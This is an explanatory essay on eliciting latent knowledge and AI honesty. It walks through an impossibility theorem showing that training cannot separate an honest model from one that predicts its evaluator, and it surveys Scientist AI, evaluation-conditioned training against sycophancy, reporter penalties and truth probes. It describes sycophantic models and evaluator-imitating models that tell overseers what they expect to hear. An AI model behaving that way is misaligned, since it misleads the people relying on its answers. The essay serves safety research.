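Friedl and colleagues judge an agent's truthfulness against a diagram of the real world, and its honesty against a diagram of how the agent represents that world. They call the second diagram the agent's beliefs, without claiming that the agent has a mind.

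Football refereeing shows how honesty and truthfulness can differ. A referee must decide whether a player is offside, and he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful, though no referee in his position could have done better.

Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a player was onside, he overrules them. He is also honest but untruthful. He has all the information he needs, but his false belief about the bribe leads him to reject it.

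Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer and the agent is capable enough to draw the right conclusion from them. The weather reporter doesn't meet the first condition, because its barometer leaves it wrong on 17% of days no matter how capable it is. A predictor that can work out exactly what happened in the vault meets that condition.

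The proof also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except the agent's reward. An insurer breaks this assumption if it uses the model's answers to decide which claims to investigate.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Rewarding true answers encourages honest ones even when the agent is sometimes wrong. Suppose an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls after the match, and he earns a point for each correct one. He doesn't always know the right call, but by his own estimate, he will earn the most points on average if he always makes the call he thinks is most likely correct, which is the honest one. Developers can likewise reward a model for true answers without seeing what it believes.

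Occasional random errors in the review would not change this. Friedl and colleagues focus on *learnable* mistakes, which occur when the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. The evaluator is the person or system that checks the answers.

The insurer's faulty moisture test produced mistakes that a model could learn, because it led investigators to misdate the damage in 500 of 600 flood claims. If it had caused only 100 such errors, and nothing in the files showed which claims were affected, the most likely recorded answer would have been the true one, so an agent that had to give a single answer would lose nothing by being honest. A model that reports probabilities would still overestimate how often the damage was old, just as random slips inflated its estimate of the fraud rate.

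If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible reward, and where the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, the agent can earn that reward only by giving the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

Real training seldom fits every case perfectly, so it might still produce an honest model despite a few learnable mistakes, as in the earlier calculation.

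### Two agents that training cannot tell apart

The impossibility theorem concerns the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer provides the training feedback, only on code that she judges accurately. After training, the agent also has to judge code with faults too subtle for her to find.

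The proof compares two agents that understand code equally well. One reports whether it thinks the code is correct, and the other reports what it thinks the engineer would say.

| Code | In training? | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and she can see why | Yes | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Faulty, and she finds the fault | Yes | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| Faulty, but she misses the fault | No | "Faulty" | "Correct" |

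The argument then takes four steps:

1. The engineer is always right about the training code, so the honest agent earns the highest possible reward there.
2. The other agent gives the same answers on that code, so it earns the same reward.
3. Somewhere outside the training set there is code that she would misjudge, and the two agents answer differently about it.
4. If the training strategy may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer.

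Adding a million more programs that the engineer judges correctly would not help, since the agents agree on all of them. A more capable agent would not be safer either, because the second agent already knows that the code in the last row is faulty. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

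Economists have designed rules that reward honesty, so a better reward might seem to solve the problem. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Similarly, forecasters graded by a scoring rule such as the Brier score can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

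Friedl and colleagues point out that these rules work because a real payment follows each answer. The auctioneer has to hand over the object, and the person scoring a forecast has to learn the outcome. But developers want a model that stays honest when it gets no reward and nobody will ever check the answer.

### What Neptune's discovery changes

Neptune's position was latent until Galle found the planet in 1846. In a causal influence diagram, his observation adds an arrow from the planet's position to the evaluator's judgment, so a reward can depend on its actual position.

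Later investigation adds arrows of this kind. The appraiser's test connects the stone itself to the recorded answer, which previously depended only on the footage. If developers train on first judgments, and the footage shows a diamond on nights when the model can tell that the stone is glass, the mistakes are learnable, and the theorems imply that every robustly capable agent is dishonest. If the appraiser corrects all of those mistakes, and the investigation's answers contain no other learnable mistakes, an honest agent becomes possible but not guaranteed.

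Later investigation can't guarantee an honest model, because the theorem applies if there is even one situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. Suppose developers in 1846 had trained a model on every question that Galle's telescope could settle. One agent might report what it believed, and another might predict what observers with that telescope would report. The two would have agreed about Neptune, but they could still have disagreed about whether a distant star had planets, which no telescope of the time could show. Astronomers first confirmed planets around other stars in the 1990s. Those discoveries made more questions checkable, but an agent that predicted what astronomers with modern instruments would report could fit the new answers too.

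The theorem also does not apply when the evaluator is never wrong. An insurer might come close to having such an evaluator in a narrow line of business, such as windscreen repairs, but the vault would need an appraiser whom nobody could deceive.

### How much does "with certainty" rule out?

The theorem would still hold if a training method produced honest models 999 times in 1,000. Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how often any method fails, or show that an agent that predicts the evaluator would be wrong often enough to matter to its users.

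Their reasoning also applies far beyond honesty, because they first prove a general lemma about any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. By the same lemma, training on photographs taken in daylight cannot guarantee that a model will recognise dogs at night. Such uncertainty is normal in machine learning, and models often work in new conditions anyway. The lack of a guarantee is more worrying for honesty, for two reasons. Predicting the evaluator's answer is a natural thing for a model to learn, since that answer is exactly what training rewards. Developers can also test a dog recogniser on photographs taken at night, but they have no correct answers for testing a model on questions that the best available evaluator gets wrong.

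The impossibility result holds even though some of its assumptions favour the developers. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct picture of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of information, an assumption they call too optimistic.

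The theorem's most important assumption is that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that the training algorithm might output any of them "for all the developers know". Indifference is not quite the same as depending only on behaviour. Two models may earn identical rewards, but training starts from one particular network and changes it in small steps, so it could reach one model far more often than the other. If someone proved that a method always reached the honest model, the method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it.

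Besides the coin flip, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* mentions "inscrutable AI reasons" for a model's choice between the two, and such reasons probably exist in real training. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, for instance, large students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than small ones did, although copying all of them would have fitted the labels better. Training clearly favors some outcomes over others, but nobody can yet predict which ones reliably enough to depend on it. The theorem is therefore best understood as a limit on what developers can be sure of until they can make such predictions.

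Recent tests don't suggest that training reliably favours the truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test methods for tasks that people cannot supervise well. Some of these methods train a model on easy questions so that it can answer hard ones, and others use no human labels. Combining methods sometimes helped, but none did reliably well on all three of the paper's challenges.

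### A case for expecting honest predictors

No direct reply to the theorem seems to have appeared by October 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued more hopefully for a system he calls Scientist AI, which would predict what is true without goals of its own. Friedl and colleagues say their results cover this proposal too.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a model that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. Developers would train it only on statements they are sure are true, such as proven theorems, and would record everything else as a claim that somebody made. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the model whenever it confidently called something true or false. At worst, it would say "unknown" about something it had worked out. He accepts that this does not solve the problem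 of eliciting latent knowledge, but considers it enough for safety, since people can refuse any plan that the model does not confidently call safe.

The theorem casts doubt on the claim that silence is the worst outcome. Error-free labels are also consistent with a model that answers "true" whenever the people who check statements would be sure of them. Such a model would be confidently wrong whenever those people would be. Bengio's argument relies on the model's errors disappearing as its data grow, which is easier to defend for cases like those in the data than for cases that would fool every checker. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk that the meaning of the model's statements could drift, which he could not completely rule out.

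Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the argument in detail. Ward is an author of both this work and the impossibility theorem. It addresses a question that Friedl and colleagues leave open, namely how likely training is to produce a bad model. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would make a specified harm too likely. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove that, under their assumptions,

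probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. These figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, but do not measure either.

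They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by chance. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10<sup>−200</sup>. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

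This is a reasonable argument against a predictor that schemes towards a harmful goal by accident. It is less convincing against one that predicts its evaluators, because the single rule "say what they would say" would produce all of its errors without any coincidence. To prevent that failure, Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on separating facts from claims in the training data. They assume that the model will come to explain what people say partly by what is true, which they say experiments still have to confirm. They also acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved", but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution.

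### What the theorem leaves open

The two agents in the proof give the same answers in training but may compute them differently, because only one has to work out what the engineer would say. If developers could see this difference, they could reward one agent and not the other, and their strategy would no longer depend only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues therefore recommend research on feedback based on a model's internal workings, but they don't offer a method.

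Examining a model's internal calculations does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose developers train a detector to find the model's beliefs in those calculations, using examples of code that the engineer has assessed correctly. The detector could fit those examples by finding the model's prediction of her assessment, so something besides the examples would have to make it find the belief instead.

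Another possibility is to change the model and watch what happens. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of the limits of testing, points out that adding noise to a model or training it further creates a different model, which may reveal something that no test of the original could. For example, added noise may stop a model from recognising a trigger that would otherwise change its behaviour.

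Developers can also try to change which of the two agents training is more likely to produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attempts this by training the model under oversight that ranges from weak to strong, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This would help only if the model extended the pattern to an evaluator better than any in training, and correct answers alone cannot guarantee that it will.

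## What besides better answers could favour the truth?

Correct answers are equally consistent with an honest model and with one that predicts what its evaluators will say, so something else has to favour the honest model. Developers could tell the model how people obtained each answer, penalise the kinds of model they don't want, look for the answer in the model's internal calculations, or change how the training data record what people say.

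### Telling the model how people obtained each answer

An insurer's files might contain adjusters' first judgments, findings from ordinary investigations and findings from a few very thorough ones. A model trained on all of them without labels to distinguish them learns a blend of the three. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* avoids this by describing each answer's evaluator to the model during training, then asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator.

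Harris and colleagues tested the method on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters a sum of two one-digit numbers and a user's answer, which was right half of the time. The model had to reply that the user was correct or incorrect. Its reward depended on a number *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| Model's reply | User is right | User is wrong |
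|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and each prompt stated it as a percentage of 1.5, so the labels ran from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%.

When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for correcting the user and *s* for agreeing. Because *s* averages 1 over the training range, a model that isn't shown the label gets the same average reward whether it always agrees or always tells the truth. A model that is shown the label gets the most reward by correcting the user when the label is below 67% and agreeing when it is above.

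The rate of false agreement was 47.9% after training without labels, 47.6% with labels that did not match the rewards, and 21.6% with correct labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with correct ones. The rates of false agreement are probably shares of all questions, because the untrained model's rate and accuracy add up to exactly 100%. If so, the model trained without labels agreed with nearly every wrong answer.

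The average of 21.6% comes from runs that varied widely. Harris and colleagues trained the model nine times with different random seeds, and three runs stayed sycophantic. If those three remained near 48%, the other six averaged about 8%. A developer would therefore have to test each trained copy before relying on it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on political writing from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by viewpoint. When they then asked the model for unbiased writing, an automatic grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training on the biased texts, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader and the model that wrote the training texts belong to the same family, which may have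 influenced the scores.

Neither experiment shows whether a model takes "ideal evaluator" to mean the truth or only a stricter judge. In the sums experiment, the two lead to the same answers, because a judge who can add and can't be swayed is always right. Honest answers had also earned the most at labels between 33% and 67%, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had already learned. In the vault experiment, "an investigation that nobody could deceive" would describe something better than any investigation in the training data.

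The Alignment Research Center discussed a similar idea in 2022. Developers would train a model on answers from increasingly careful judges, numbered in order, and then ask for the answer of a judge with a very high number. The objection resembles the earlier one about sensors that don't exist. If no real judge could have earned that number, the model might treat it as an accident, and its prediction could then be worthless. Without the numbers, the model might learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than the best one in the data, and that judge would still miss some tampering.

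Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may discount labels to which it assigns low probability, but are uncertain how serious this is. They expect a label to have some influence, because it only has to resolve the model's uncertainty about some part of the evaluation. They also argue that people can describe how they gave feedback more easily than they can give perfect feedback. This is plausible for the faulty moisture test once someone has discovered the fault, but until then nobody can mention it in a label.

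### Penalising the reporters that developers don't want

Christiano and colleagues considered adding a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the recorded answers + penalty

If two reporters fit the answers equally well, training favours the one with the lower penalty. It is hard to find a property to penalise that always gives a simulator a higher penalty than the direct translator.

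A preference for the simpler reporter is the obvious candidate, but the translator can be the more complicated of the two when the predictor works at a very fine level, as the Game of Life example showed. Christiano and colleagues add that this can happen even if the reporter answers only one question.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. To answer even one question, a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already calculated. But if the reasoning in the training cases is fairly easy, simulating it takes a fixed amount of computing time, while translation takes more as the predictor grows. Harder cases would help only if the predictor can solve them, and it might be as unable to decrypt a message, for example, as a person is. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the right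 choice of cases could give the translator a lasting advantage. These would have to be cases that the predictor has already worked out but that a person would need a great deal of reasoning to settle from the observation.

Developers could also penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that shows the diamond, takes the real diamond, and leaves. Hours later, the screen tears on camera. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator of the first observer can't answer until the predictor has forecast the whole video, because the tear would change the observer's mind.

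In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, its calculations already establish that the observer will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet that the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it computes either that the diamond is safe or that the observer will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours it.

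Later investigation increases both of these penalties for a simulator. To predict the appraiser's answer, a reporter has to work out what will happen through the next day and what her test will show. But the same shortcut still exists if the thief swaps the stone only when he has a copy that is certain to pass her test.

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose tampering occurs on two nights with almost identical actions and footage, but is obvious on only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only on that night is probably predicting what people would notice. This check could fail if the reporter has learned to make its answers look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this, and that it may take less computation than translating. They describe their argument as "very far from watertight", and think a consistency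 check might still give the translator a large advantage.

The Alignment Research Center's prize competition in early 2022 produced more ways to favour the translator. One entry proposed penalising abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, raising a screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The simulator answers "no" nine times and then "yes", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The translator gives nearly the same answer every time. The table gives counterexamples to this proposal and three others.

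| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Reward answers that help a second AI work out the predictor's state | The reporter passes on information in details that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
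| Penalise the use of many parts of the predictor's state | Predicting what a person will believe can take fewer parts than finding out what is true |
| Enlarge the predictor step by step and penalise large changes to the reporter | The predictor acquires a new way of making predictions, and simulating a person is the simplest way to cover it |

Neither the 2021 report nor the prize results includes a test of any of these penalties on a trained model. A penalty could help without guaranteeing that training favours the truth. In the earlier calculation, a 5,000-nat penalty on the simulator would let training tolerate about 1,090 more mistaken answers. Nobody knows how large the effect of a real penalty would be.

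### Looking for the answer inside the model

A language model calculates long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a particular fact from these activations. A probe might recover what the model has computed even when the model's answer is false.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to find such a probe without any recorded answers. They called it *contrast-consistent search*, and it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

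1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Search for a probe that assigns consistent and confident probabilities to the two versions.

If *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> are the probabilities that the two versions are true, the search makes this quantity small:

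[*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>)]² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because otherwise the probe could always output 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the same models directly. Probes trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%.

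The search doesn't determine which end of its scale means "yes". In the evaluation, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some answers. A more basic objection is that other things besides truth also reverse when someone negates a statement. If the appraiser would agree that the stone is a diamond, she would deny that it isn't, so a probe that had found the model's prediction of her verdict would satisfy both terms just as well.

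### Models that answer falsely for Bob

To test whether probes find the truth or the model's likely answer, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In one set, for example, the model responds to "Bob" prompts by accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

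In the hardest test, a probe learned from easy questions with Alice's name and then judged hard questions with Bob's. Its score was the share of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth that it recovered. The best kind of probe, trained on labelled pairs of "yes" and "no" versions, recovered 75% of that gap, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. The probes did worse on average when the wording of the questions varied, although the best ones did only slightly worse.

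Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. The method is attractive mainly because it could also learn from questions nobody can answer, but the share fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that learning without labels brought no direct benefit, but they found it encouraging that the method rarely ended up predicting what the model would say.

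This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the probes would find the truth in the vault. The models learned Alice's correct answers in the same training as Bob's errors, so a feature meaning "what Alice would say" would have worked as well for the probes as one meaning "what is true". Bob is like the first observer and Alice is like an appraiser who is never wrong, and the tests include no case in which both are mistaken. In the experiments by Roger and colleagues, a classifier failed on faked profits, which is a reason to be cautious about the probes.

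More recent results are mixed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear probes don't reliably identify what a model treats as true. One reason it gives for caution is that a model may have too little support for both a statement and its negation, so the paper proposes a probe with three answers: true, false and neither. Contrast-consistent search has no third answer because it penalises undecided probes.

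*Social Priors* (2026) reports much better figures for simple facts. Its probe learned from labelled statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. On 200 held-out statements, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in all 15 models tested. At a threshold that accepted 5% of false statements, the probe accepted 76% of true ones in a typical model. The two findings can both be right if probes work well on familiar facts and poorly on statements for which a model's uncertainty is high. An insurer would mostly need help with those uncertain statements.

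*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds a reason to be careful with methods that use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues had found that truth was often prominent enough in the activations to be found by looking for the largest differences between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. But in the 2026 paper's carefully balanced dataset, true and false statements were mixed together along the directions in which activations varied most, and separated only along less prominent ones. A method that looks for the most prominent differences could therefore find something other than truth.

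### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns from the sentence "the damage is older than the policy" in the same way whether it comes from a customer, an investigator or a novel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI that would instead learn who said it. Scientist AI would explain observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. It would develop theories about the world and use them to work out how probable an answer is.

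*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, describes the data in more detail. Direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven mathematics count as facts, and each claim is recorded with who made it, where and when. The insurer's dataset would then state as fact that the investigator wrote on 3 May that the damage is older than the policy, but not that the damage is older. The model treats that claim as a hypothesis and estimates its probability from all the records. It can answer at once, or it can first consider explanations, such as "the moisture test is faulty", and average over them.

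This approach suits a dataset of investigated answers because an investigator's mistake no longer makes the training data false. If she wrote that recent damage was old, it is still true that she wrote it, which is all the data records. Ordinary training rewards a model for repeating her mistake when someone asks about the damage, whereas here the model has to explain the mistake. If dated photographs contradicted the moisture test in twenty flood claims, the model could infer that the test was unreliable and discount it in the other claims.

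The plan depends on sorting the data correctly. "The camera recorded an image of a diamond" is true every night, but "there was a diamond on the pedestal" is not always true. LawZero's example of a factual statement is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which has to be inferred from thermometer readings. In the vault, an AI that tampers with instruments could exploit that kind of inference to get false statements into the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the observations to mislead the model. They specify what the sorting must achieve but don't give a finished procedure for it.

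Even if the sorting were perfect, the model could interpret a hypothesis in more than one way. Its examples of facts would all be things that somebody measured or proved, so it could take "The stone is a diamond" to mean either that the stone is a diamond or that a good enough measurement would identify it as one. These meanings differ when a fake diamond passes every test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the wording alone can't fix the meaning, and rely on the wider pattern of evidence to fix it. The impossibility theorem suggests that correct data can't guarantee that the model learns the intended meaning.

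The case for the design is theoretical so far. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who think the approach would be less sound in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter.

### How many investigated answers would these approaches need?

Only some of these approaches need many investigated answers, and they use them for different purposes. None of the experiments involved people going back to investigate a case, so the numbers in the table are a rough guide.

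| Approach | Use for investigated answers | Examples in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the evaluator | Training answers, each with a description of how people obtained it | 2,560 sums, or 6,300 political prompts |
| Penalties on the reporter | Ordinary training answers | No experiments |
| Contrast-consistent search | Deciding which end of the scale means "yes" | No answers in training, but known answers in the evaluation |
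| Probes trained on answers | Training the probe | Up to 4,000 for each probe in the work of Mallen and colleagues, 1,416 in *Social Priors* |
| Scientist AI | Evidence about the facts and about which sources are reliable | No experiments |

Contrast-consistent search would need the fewest investigated answers. If its probe separates true from false on 71% of questions, using a single investigated answer to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true" would give the wrong result 29% of the time. Taking the majority of 21 answers would reduce that risk to about 2%.

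Describing the evaluator would instead require the insurer to have answers of several known qualities, because a thousand investigations of the same quality would give the model no pattern to extend. The insurer could include cheap first judgments, as long as it labelled them as such.

A probe can be useful without being more accurate than the investigators. Mallen and colleagues point out that it helps if the probe makes different mistakes from the investigators. Suppose investigators are wrong on 5% of 10,000 claims, a probe is wrong on 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Reinvestigating the 2,300 claims on which they disagree would uncover about 400 of the investigators' 500 mistakes, while reinvestigating 2,300 random claims would uncover about 115. The advantage disappears if the probe has learned the investigators' mistakes, so the insurer should train it on claims settled by other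 evidence, such as dated photographs, rather than by the moisture test.
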